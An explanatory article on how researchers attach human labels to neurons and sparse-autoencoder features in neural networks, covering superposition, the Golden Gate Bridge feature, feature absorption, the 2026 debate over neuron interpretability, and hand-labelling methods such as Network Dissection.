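# How Human Meaning Is Attached to the Learned Features of Neural Networks

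## What a learned feature is and what it means to label one

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers in it. Engineers choose the form of the arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in many small steps until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody decides during training what any quantity inside the network should stand for, but researchers often find quantities in trained networks that rise and fall with something a person can recognise, such as a curve in an image or the mention of a city in a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies networks' internal computations as well as their outputs, find and name such quantities. A label is the word, phrase or sentence that a researcher, or a language model the researcher uses, attaches to such a quantity to state what it stands for.

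### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It takes in many numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For each input to the network, the neuron produces a single number, called its activation. Neurons that work in parallel form a layer, and the layers run in sequence. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers at one layer, which they treat as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

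Nearly all language models are transformers, which handle text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a transformer carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. The list begins as an embedding, a learned list that stands for the token alone. Each layer then contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP block, which holds the neurons and works on each token separately. Each block uses the current list to compute a new one of the same length, which is added to the current list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, writes the residual stream after any layer as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all blocks up to that point.

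Inside an MLP, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives single neurons a special status. No such operation singles out individual entries of the residual stream, so a property of the text may be represented along any direction in it. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares these directions to sliders whose values successive layers adjust.

### Features as directions

A feature is any internal quantity that somebody proposes as a unit of meaning. It can be a single neuron, but more often it is a direction in the space of activations. Researchers measure how strongly such a feature is present with a dot product, multiplying the activation and the direction entry by entry and adding the results.

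Suppose a model's residual stream has only three numbers, and the direction d = (0.6, 0, −0.8) corresponds to mentions of bridges. On one token the activation is (2, 1, −1). Its dot product with d is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + (−1) × (−0.8) = 2.0, so the feature is strongly active. On another token the activation is (1, 5, 0.5), and the dot product is only 0.6 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.2. The second activation is larger overall, but most of it lies in the second coordinate, where d is zero. A neuron is the special case in which the direction has a 1 in one position and zeros in all the others.

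A researcher can also use d to change an activation. Adding 3d to the first activation makes it (3.8, 1, −3.4) and raises the reading from 2.0 to 5.0. Raising, lowering or removing a feature like this while the network runs is called an intervention, and it is the main way to find out whether the feature has any effect.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls neurons "architectural coordinates" and features "hypotheses about variables used by the model". A neuron exists as part of the network's architecture, but a proposed feature may turn out to play no part in the computation. Some concepts may also not lie along single directions. Barez and colleagues treat the linear representation hypothesis, which says that they do, as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

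### Polysemantic units and superposition

Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes them much harder to label. Such neurons are called polysemantic. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. An accurate label for a polysemantic neuron has to be a list, and a high activation doesn't show which item on the list is present.

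The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Two neurons can illustrate the idea. Their activations span a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, the dot product of any two is −0.5, and each neuron takes part in at least two of the three features. Each feature is read by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU recovers the correct strengths by setting the negative readings to zero. When the first and second features are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear half as strong as they are.

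Superposition is therefore useful when features seldom occur together, and most topics are absent from most text. Larger networks also have more room for features than the plane suggests. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) explains that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, however, and researchers dispute how much of the observed polysemanticity it explains.

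### Sparse autoencoders

If features do overlap in this way, somebody has to recover their directions without knowing them beforehand. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength f for every item in a large dictionary. For each item it takes a dot product with a learned list of weights, adds a constant and applies ReLU. The decoder holds a direction d for every item and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

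x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a learned constant. With all directions scaled to length 1, training lowers the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

averaged over a great many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second is a sparsity penalty, a charge on every strength above zero, and λ sets the rate.

The three-number activation (2, 1, −1) illustrates the trade-off between the two terms. If we leave out b and use one dictionary item with direction (0.6, 0, −0.8) and strength 2, the reconstruction is (1.2, 0, −1.6), with a squared error of 0.64 + 1 + 0.36 = 2. Adding a second item with direction (0, 1, 0) and strength 1 reduces the error to 1 and adds λ to the penalty, so the loss goes down if λ is below 1. However, the penalty also makes the strengths too low. At λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the second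 item has strength 0.75, although the activation contains 1 of it. Researchers call this shrinkage, and some newer designs avoid it by replacing the penalty with a limit. A Top-k autoencoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the usual range for k.

Each item in the finished dictionary, called a dictionary feature, has an index number, a direction and a strength on every input. It has no name, because the loss has no term for meaning.

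### One label from start to finish

The best-known label in the field is "Golden Gate Bridge". In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) gave it to a dictionary feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. The case includes every step of labeling: choosing a unit, gathering evidence about it, writing a label, testing the label and using it.

The team trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million items. On average, fewer than 300 items were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the items in the largest dictionary never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. Item 31,164,353 was among those that did. The team presented it alongside three others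 because their meanings looked straightforward, and warned that the four were not representative.

Templeton and colleagues first looked at the feature's top-activating examples, the inputs in a dataset on which it is most active. These include a passage about a park next to the Golden Gate Bridge, one about travellers hoping to see the bridge before sunset, and one about a different bridge that people compare to the Golden Gate. They also drew random examples from evenly spaced levels of activation, down to zero, because the top examples show only the extreme cases. Their label covers descriptions of the bridge and references to it.

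Labeling the feature "Golden Gate Bridge" implies that the bridge is the subject whenever the feature is active, and that the feature responds reliably to text about the bridge. To test the first claim, the team had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rate roughly 1,000 activations from 0 (unrelated to the label) to 3 (a clean match). All the strong activations received high ratings. Some weaker ones were on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained on text alone. When the team fed in the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Japanese, Russian and Greek, with any bracketed English removed, no other feature had a higher average activation. The second claim was harder to measure, and the team left it for later work.

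The other claim was that the feature influences what the model does. Examples cannot settle this, because a feature might respond reliably to something without affecting the model's behavior. So the team intervened at every token. They split the residual stream into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error, set the bridge feature in the reconstruction to ten times its highest recorded value, added the error back unchanged, and ran the later layers. The model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

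Anthropic used the label publicly in the same week. *Golden Gate Claude* describes a version of the model with the feature turned up, which was online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that could not wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the name "Golden Gate Bridge". It points out that at the feature's median activation, the text counts as irrelevant to the bridge on Anthropic's own scale, and it compares naming the feature after its strongest examples to calling water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues had written that they did not expect very weak activations to mean much, and that the largest ones have the most impact on behaviour. These points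 can both be true. The label is well supported at high activations, which also matter most to the output, but it describes the text poorly on perhaps half the occasions when the feature is active.

### A hypothesis from outside

The model does not use the label in its computations. Sonnet was using whatever that direction represents before anyone looked at it, and its outputs would have been the same if the team had chosen the label "San Francisco landmarks" instead. A label is a hypothesis about an internal quantity, and further evidence can overturn it.

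The same team tested possible labels for another feature of Sonnet, which was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program. The feature also responded to the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not respond to the same misspelling in ordinary English, so it did not stand for typing errors in general. It also responded to division by zero, where nothing is misspelled. The team concluded that the feature stood for a broad variety of errors in code. An intervention supported this label. When the feature was turned up, the model produced an error message for a program that had nothing wrong with it.

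Even a label that survives such checks may be only the closest human phrase for the feature. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. Bricken and colleagues took no side on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "a convenient post-hoc description". What would make a label true is also disputed.

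How useful a set of labels is depends on three further questions. The first is whether labelling can keep up with the scale of the networks. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team's largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. They estimate that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working items to get its own feature. No group of people could read the examples for that many items.

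The second question is how much of a label comes from the network and how much from the interpreter, who picks the dictionary, the examples and the words. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest of the three dictionaries corresponds to eleven narrower features in the largest, so even the number of features to label depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

The third is whether labels transfer. The examples behind the Golden Gate Bridge label came from general collections of text, mostly from the web, and did not include the assistant conversations on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model. A label that fits general text may not fit when the same feature becomes active on medical records, or when researchers apply the method to a network that processes protein sequences instead of text.

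## Choosing the unit to be labelled

A label can only be as specific as the unit it describes. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, so its label has to list them all, however well it is worded. A different unit might allow a separate label for each. For that reason, many researchers switched from neurons to dictionary features around 2023. In 2026, several groups returned to neurons, with evidence that the field had misjudged them.

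### Why researchers left neurons

The case against labelling individual neurons began with one in Inception v1 that responded to both cats and cars, and that seemed typical. Researchers at the time thought people could make sense of only about 5% of the neurons in the network's last layer, according to 高允毅 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press report on the later dispute.

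More evidence came from *Zoom In* (2020), in which Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues traced the connections between neurons in the same network. They showed a car feature that appeared to spread, one layer later, over a set of neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. They thought the network was storing the car signal on the dog neurons, where later layers could recover it with little interference because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture. They used this circuit to introduce the idea of superposition to the field.

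Neurons in language models looked even less promising. Anthropic (2022) reported that neurons in large language models seemed rarely to correspond to clean features. In 2023 an automated labelling project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, according to Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Bricken and colleagues found that the median neuron in their model scored zero on their 14-point rubric for human raters. They concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and sparse autoencoders became the usual alternative.

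### What dictionaries brought with them

Dictionary features have problems of their own. The mildest is feature splitting, as when a "San Francisco" feature corresponds to eleven narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting using a property with a known right answer, the first letter of a token. They trained k-sparse probes, simple classifiers that can use only k dictionary items. If one item captures a letter, a second adds almost nothing to the probe's accuracy, so a jump in accuracy when k goes from 1 to 2 means that two items share the letter. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, the score jumped for L but hardly changed for N. Splitting was more frequent in dictionaries that use fewer items per token.

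A split feature can still have accurate labels, though they are narrower. Absorption does more damage because a specific feature takes over some of the cases that belong to a general feature, and the general feature stops responding to them.

The training loss rewards this. Suppose that one direction, s, stands for "begins with S" and another, w, stands for everything else about the word "short". Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. Other words beginning with S give the activation s, and "short" gives s + w. A dictionary with the items s and w reconstructs "short" from two strengths of 1, with a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with the items s and (s + w)/√2 reconstructs it from the combined item alone, at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, and the penalty on the other S-words is λ in either case, so training favours the second dictionary.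 Its item for "begins with S" has to be inactive on "short". An encoder can achieve this by using the weights s − w for that item, which give 1 on the other S-words and 0 on "short". A Top-k autoencoder has no penalty, but its training similarly favours the combined item, which uses one of the k active items allowed where s and w would use two.

The label "begins with S" would look excellent on this item's top-activating examples, because they all begin with S and exclude the S words on which the item fails to activate. Templeton and colleagues did not test the "Golden Gate Bridge" label for such omissions. Chanin and colleagues look for absorption by identifying the items that share a letter, then searching for tokens where none of those items activates and another item supplies the letter. They found higher rates of absorption in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. A researcher who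 trains a larger dictionary to get more specific labels may therefore make the general labels less reliable.

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that do not break down further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They first moved items from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, which they call stitching. Some of the items could replace existing ones, but others improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, which showed that it had been incomplete. They also trained another autoencoder on the directions of a finished dictionary and found that many of its items broke down into combinations of items from a smaller dictionary. For example, an item for Einstein split into parts for "scientist", "Germany"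 and "famous person". "Einstein" may still be a good label for that item even though the item isn't a basic unit. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the dictionary size to suit the task if no better unit is found.

Even two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same model and data, can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights. With dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on an MLP block of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Paulo and Belrose saw the same effect in several layers of three models. Top-k autoencoders depended on the seed more than the older design with a sparsity penalty, even at equal sparsity.

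A label from one run can still be true of the item it belongs to, but Paulo and Belrose undermine the idea that a labelled dictionary is an inventory of the model's concepts, because another run would have produced a largely different one. They recommend treating the dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". Neurons do not have this problem, because everyone who opens the same model finds the same neurons.

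### Small circuits made of neurons

That stability would be of little use if explaining a simple behaviour took a huge number of neurons, as earlier comparisons with dictionaries had suggested. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a flaw in those comparisons. They studied circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for one behaviour. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Its preference, m, is the difference between the scores it gives the two verbs.

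To test a circuit, the researchers replace every unit outside it with that unit's average value and run the model. The circuit's score is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that all the units have their average values. If the whole model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.6 and the averaged units by 0, the score is 0.9. (Faithfulness here is a property of a circuit. A faithful label is a different thing.) They also remove the circuit and check that the preference disappears.

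Earlier work had compared dictionary items with the outputs of the MLP block. Those outputs come after a matrix has mixed the neurons' activations into the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no special status. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each unit's effect closed the remaining gap with dictionaries, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores. On questions that require the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state capital, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

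Neurons also have the advantage of leaving no reconstruction error. Nobody can label the error that a dictionary leaves, and the dictionary circuits in this experiment could include it as a unit. But a small circuit doesn't guarantee good labels, since each of the 200 neurons might still respond to a dozen unrelated things in other text.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, took up that possibility in the October essay, beginning with the evidence he had helped to publish. According to the essay, the cat and car neuron detects V shapes. The older method for studying it started from a blank image and adjusted the pixels until the neuron responded as strongly as possible. Cats and dogs are so common in the training pictures that whiskers and fur appeared in the results. 高允毅 describes how Cammarata's team made the artificial images produce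 activity in the network closer to that produced by real photographs, and also looked at what suppresses the neuron. Fox faces, flames, the noses of cars and V-shaped jets of water excite it, and round shapes suppress it.

When examined with similar methods, the supposed dog neurons in the 2020 circuit turn out to detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Cars seen from the front fit that description as much as dogs do. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the combination that was supposed to hide the car, and knows of no other published circuit of the same form.

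Many neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 were still hard to understand, and Cammarata attributes most of this to the architecture. After retraining the network with newer design features but the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

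In the harshest of these tests, as 高允毅 reports it, Cammarata cut a layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained from scratch. One neuron covered curves and rings, replacing ten earlier curve detectors, and the others were readable too, whereas superposition would predict neurons with jumbled responses. The result is striking, but a layer full of curve detectors is one of the less likely places to find superposition, because superposition helps only with features that seldom occur together and curves appear in nearly every photograph.

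For language models the essay's main figure is about neuron poles. The simple ReLU neuron can't produce a negative number, but neurons in most current language models multiply two readings of the residual stream:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU(g) acts as a gate. It is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. With g = 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u = 2 and about −5.7 when u = −2. The positive and negative sides of the activation can respond to quite different text, and each side is called a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

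Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. A neuron that marks one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two clean poles, but it needs two labels. If the 90% applied to each pole independently, only 81% of neurons would have a single main role at each pole.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining variety to what the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from its first use to a related one, and from there to the next. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

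The weakness of this account is that a patient reader can find a path of reasonable steps between almost any two things. 高允毅 repeats an example that leads from rapeseed flowers to broccoli through a dog in a flower field. The account can be tested only by checking whether the steps appear in the right order during training. Cammarata retrained the original Inception v1 to follow its least readable neurons as they developed, and found that they expanded to related concepts. Even so, a short label will usually name the concept a neuron started with and leave out those it added later.

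### Removing weak activations and testing descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) quantify some of these claims in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. Cammarata is a co-author, so the paper is not an independent check. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each layer's neurons into groups called experts and uses a router to send each token to a few of them.

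To test how much weak activations matter, researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's effect came from its extreme values, above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If that is right, a label that fits only strong activations accounts for more of a neuron's effect than the share of activations it covers would suggest.

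Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each of a neuron's strong activations and which later neurons use it. They grouped the activations that work in the same way, rather than asking whether the texts that activate the neuron resemble each other, and called each group a mode. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that accounts for nearly all of the effect. One neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

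AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. First, a judge model given only the description distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In the second test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a model had predicted from the description alone. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. In the third test, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

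The 95% is the easiest of these results to achieve. Random passages rarely mention Colorado or anything close to it, so a judge could reject most of them with a label as loose as "places in the United States". The 73% is more informative, because using a loose label would put activation back in the wrong places.

### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

Earlier work had mostly labelled neurons by the inputs that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) labelled them by their effect. A neuron with activation a adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a list of weights fixed after training. Many different inputs can produce the same a, but every input can only make the neuron push the residual stream along w, in one direction or the other.

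Their clearest case is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active when a prompt calls for the name of a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and also when a prompt calls for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of w, which makes the token "John" more likely. A researcher who checked only positive activations would have missed this effect. Someone labelling the neuron's inputs would write "password software and the New Testament" and call it polysemantic, and an automated description of what activates it does not mention John.

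Shone and Dunlap interpreted w for many neurons using the J-lens, Anthropic's technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output would mean roughly the same thing in most other layers, and that when many neurons together supply a fact, most of them represent concepts related to it.

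The low figure relies on the J-lens, which averages measurements of how small changes at one layer affect the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some text positions contribute very noisy measurements that corrupt the average. The figure is also narrower in scope than the older complaint about polysemantic neurons, because it covers only their effects on the output. "Adds the name John" is a good label for predicting what happens when a neuron is active, but not for predicting when it will be active. A full account of the neuron needs one label for its inputs and another for its output, and only the output label is short.

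### What the percentages depend on

The strength of all these results depends on the choice of threshold. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. At a high threshold the neuron responds to one subject and the label "the Titanic" fits, but at a lower one "ships and steam-age travel" would be closer, and a strict judge might count two or three subjects. Cammarata says that the 90% varies with the threshold and with what one counts as "one thing", and that he included a number mainly because early readers of the essay wanted one. In smaller samples, and considering only strong activations, the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures rises to about 97%.

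The threshold problem affects dictionary features as well as neurons, since the "Golden Gate Bridge" label also depends on the threshold. A fair comparison would have the same judges rate both kinds of unit at the same thresholds. 高允毅 reports one such comparison from Cammarata, in which dictionary features responded to a range of inputs several times broader than the original neurons did. If that holds in language models, dictionaries would lose their main advantage.

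It is harder to decide what counts as one meaning, because this isn't a matter of measurement. The "John" neuron has one meaning if we count by token, but two if we count by what the token refers to, which can be a person or a piece of software. Whether any fact about the network decides between these descriptions depends on what makes a label true.

The result on weak activations is easier to check, and a pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026), has done so in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The group points out that Tigges and colleagues, who took their sparsity figures from one model, kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts the router chose but did not touch the shared expert, which processes every token. If the shared expert is included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%, still well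 above the original 7.8%.

The group then fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models get larger. The number of neurons needed still rises, because the models grow faster than the share falls.

| Model family | Size in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
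|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers mean that explaining nearly everything the largest Gemma 3 model does on a single token would require consulting 286,000 labels. Circuits like those of Arora and colleagues are much smaller because they explain one narrow behaviour. The large count doesn't imply that any individual neuron is hard to label.

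The group also questions whether neurons in mixture-of-experts models are as selective as they look, since each expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens in place of the router. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore comes from the sorting. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. A label based on the sorted tokens would still be accurate in normal use, because the neuron never receives any others. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, similarly asks which texts Goodfire used and whether the labels would hold on stranger ones.

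### Where superposition may remain

The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes ways in which a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, two neurons represent two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't overlap. Finding polysemantic neurons therefore doesn't prove superposition. Superposition could also be real even if most neurons turn out to be readable, because features may overlap in some other part of the network.

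In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes this middle position, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, and gives four reasons. Overlap everywhere would produce too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saves. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Finally, VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a network's parameters into components, finds fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, so the components would not have to share neurons.

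*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from the Transformer Circuits Thread, gives direct evidence of crowding in the residual stream. Anthropic researchers trained a one-layer transformer and worked out the strength of every direct link between its parts. The model has 2.9 million parameters but about 331 million links, nearly all of which pass through a residual stream of only 256 numbers. Training can't adjust so many links separately, and some end up with values that serve no purpose. After the token "IN", as in the capitalised word ACETYLCHOLINE, the strongest direct link makes the continuation "utions" more likely. That continuation never follows "IN" in the training data, so the link can only make predictions worse. Removing the least effective 70% of the links raised the loss by only 0.01. A strong link between two units may therefore be interference, and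 an explanation built on it would be wrong even if both units were labelled correctly.

The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is a direction in the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own to label instead. Researchers could describe the same activation through the neurons that contributed to it. This is more practical than it once seemed, because a neuron's output turns out to mean much the same in most layers, but it would involve far more units. A dictionary describes a token with at most a few hundred items, but it reconstructs the activation imperfectly and depends on a training run that might have come out differently.

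## Labels written by people

Researchers first labelled neurons by hand, after inspecting what made each one active. Nobody can do this for millions of dictionary features, but hand-written labels are still the usual standard for judging automated ones. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they trusted no metric more than human judgement. The reliability of that judgement depends on what evidence the labeller looked at and whether a second labeller would agree.

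### From examples to a phrase

In its simplest form, labeling a feature by hand takes a minute or less. *C²R* (2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, prints its instructions to annotators. They received documents that activated a feature, starting with the strongest activations, with the activating words highlighted. They then wrote one sentence of at most 30 words that covered all the highlighted words and was neither too specific nor too broad.

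A researcher who wants to be sure of a label does much more work. Bricken and colleagues did this for several features of a small one-layer language model, including one they labelled "Arabic script".

People get the idea for a label from the examples that activate the feature most strongly, but weaker activations may have a different cause. These examples also leave out texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature, as happens with feature absorption.

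Examples from lower ranges address the first of these gaps. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where it was strongly active. The weak activations are hard to interpret. The label may be too narrow, or the dictionary's direction may lie at a slight angle to the one the model uses, so that the feature also responds to some unrelated text.

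The team could calculate these shares because Arabic characters have their own range of computer codes, which a program can recognise. The program also found Arabic text that the feature missed. In a random sample, the feature was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", and a second Arabic feature was active instead. Most labels cannot be checked this way. Bricken and colleagues give the example of text about fantasy games, which no simple program can identify, so a person has to judge each passage.

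Next, the labeller looks at the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. Multiplying the feature's direction by the weights that lead to the output gives a list of them. For the Arabic feature, the top tokens are Arabic characters and pieces of them. This evidence is partly independent of the examples, because the autoencoder wasn't trained on the model's outputs. It can also explain activations that look like mistakes. A feature for DNA sequences was active on the punctuation before "TCT" in "5'-TCT", which isn't DNA but is a sign that DNA comes next. However, the listed effects may be too small to matter, or the feature may be active only where other features make the same tokens very unlikely. In a model with many layers, the list also leaves out the feature's effects through later layers.

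Test prompts can separate things that usually occur together in the data. In a 2026 post on LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a feature that seemed to respond to the word "video". Sentences about music videos did not activate it, and it turned out to respond to recorded evidence. They also recommend testing pairs of sentences that differ only in the element under test, and sentences designed to show that the current label is wrong. However, labellers can only test the alternatives they think of.

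Finally, the labeller changes the feature's activation and checks whether the output fits the label. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they gave the model a list of the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest recorded value, the continuation fitted the label. An intervention can show that a feature affects the output, but not when the feature is normally active. The change also has to be moderate, since Parkhamchuk and Payne got gibberish when they turned features up too far.

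People then summarise all this evidence in a very short phrase. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 labels that experts had written for *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). The labels averaged three words, and only 235 of them were different. The experts used "plural nouns" for 101 features across two models and 18 layers. They knew more than they put in the labels, since they wrote in their notes that one of these features was active in algebra and another in scientific writing. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had a note that qualified the label with a word such as "mostly" or "except".

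All 101 features may well respond to plural nouns, so reusing the label isn't an error in itself. It becomes a problem when somebody reports that a model "uses its plural noun feature", because the label doesn't identify which of the 101 features they mean.

### Network Dissection

Free phrases are also hard to compare, because two people can describe the same thing in different words. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by starting with concepts that people had named without looking at any network. A program then matched those concepts to units.

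The human labels came from Broden, a collection of images the team assembled from five existing datasets. Annotators had outlined regions of the images and named what they contained. After merging synonyms, the team had 1,197 concepts, covering objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can belong to several concepts, so a point on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". But textures and scenes apply to a whole image, and a program assigned the colours.

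The networks were convolutional, which means that each unit applies the same weights at every position in the image. Its output is therefore a grid of activations, and the method uses this grid to see where in the image the unit is active. For each unit k, the program finds a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. If M is the marked area and L is the area that people labelled with concept c, the score is the intersection over union:

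IoU(k, c) = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The vertical bars denote the number of pixels, and the sums run over all images with labels of the relevant kind. The score is 1 when the two areas coincide and 0 when they never overlap. The unit takes the concept with the highest score as its label if that score is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's marked area covers 500 pixels across the whole dataset, 200 on lamps and 300 on the walls behind them. Lamps cover 800 pixels in total and walls cover 9,000. The score for "lamp" is 200 / (500 + 800 − 200) = 0.18, and the score for "wall" is 300 / (500 + 9,000 − 300) = 0.03. The unit is labeled a lamp detector even though most of its marked area is wall, because it leaves 8,700 of the 9,000 wall pixels unmarked.

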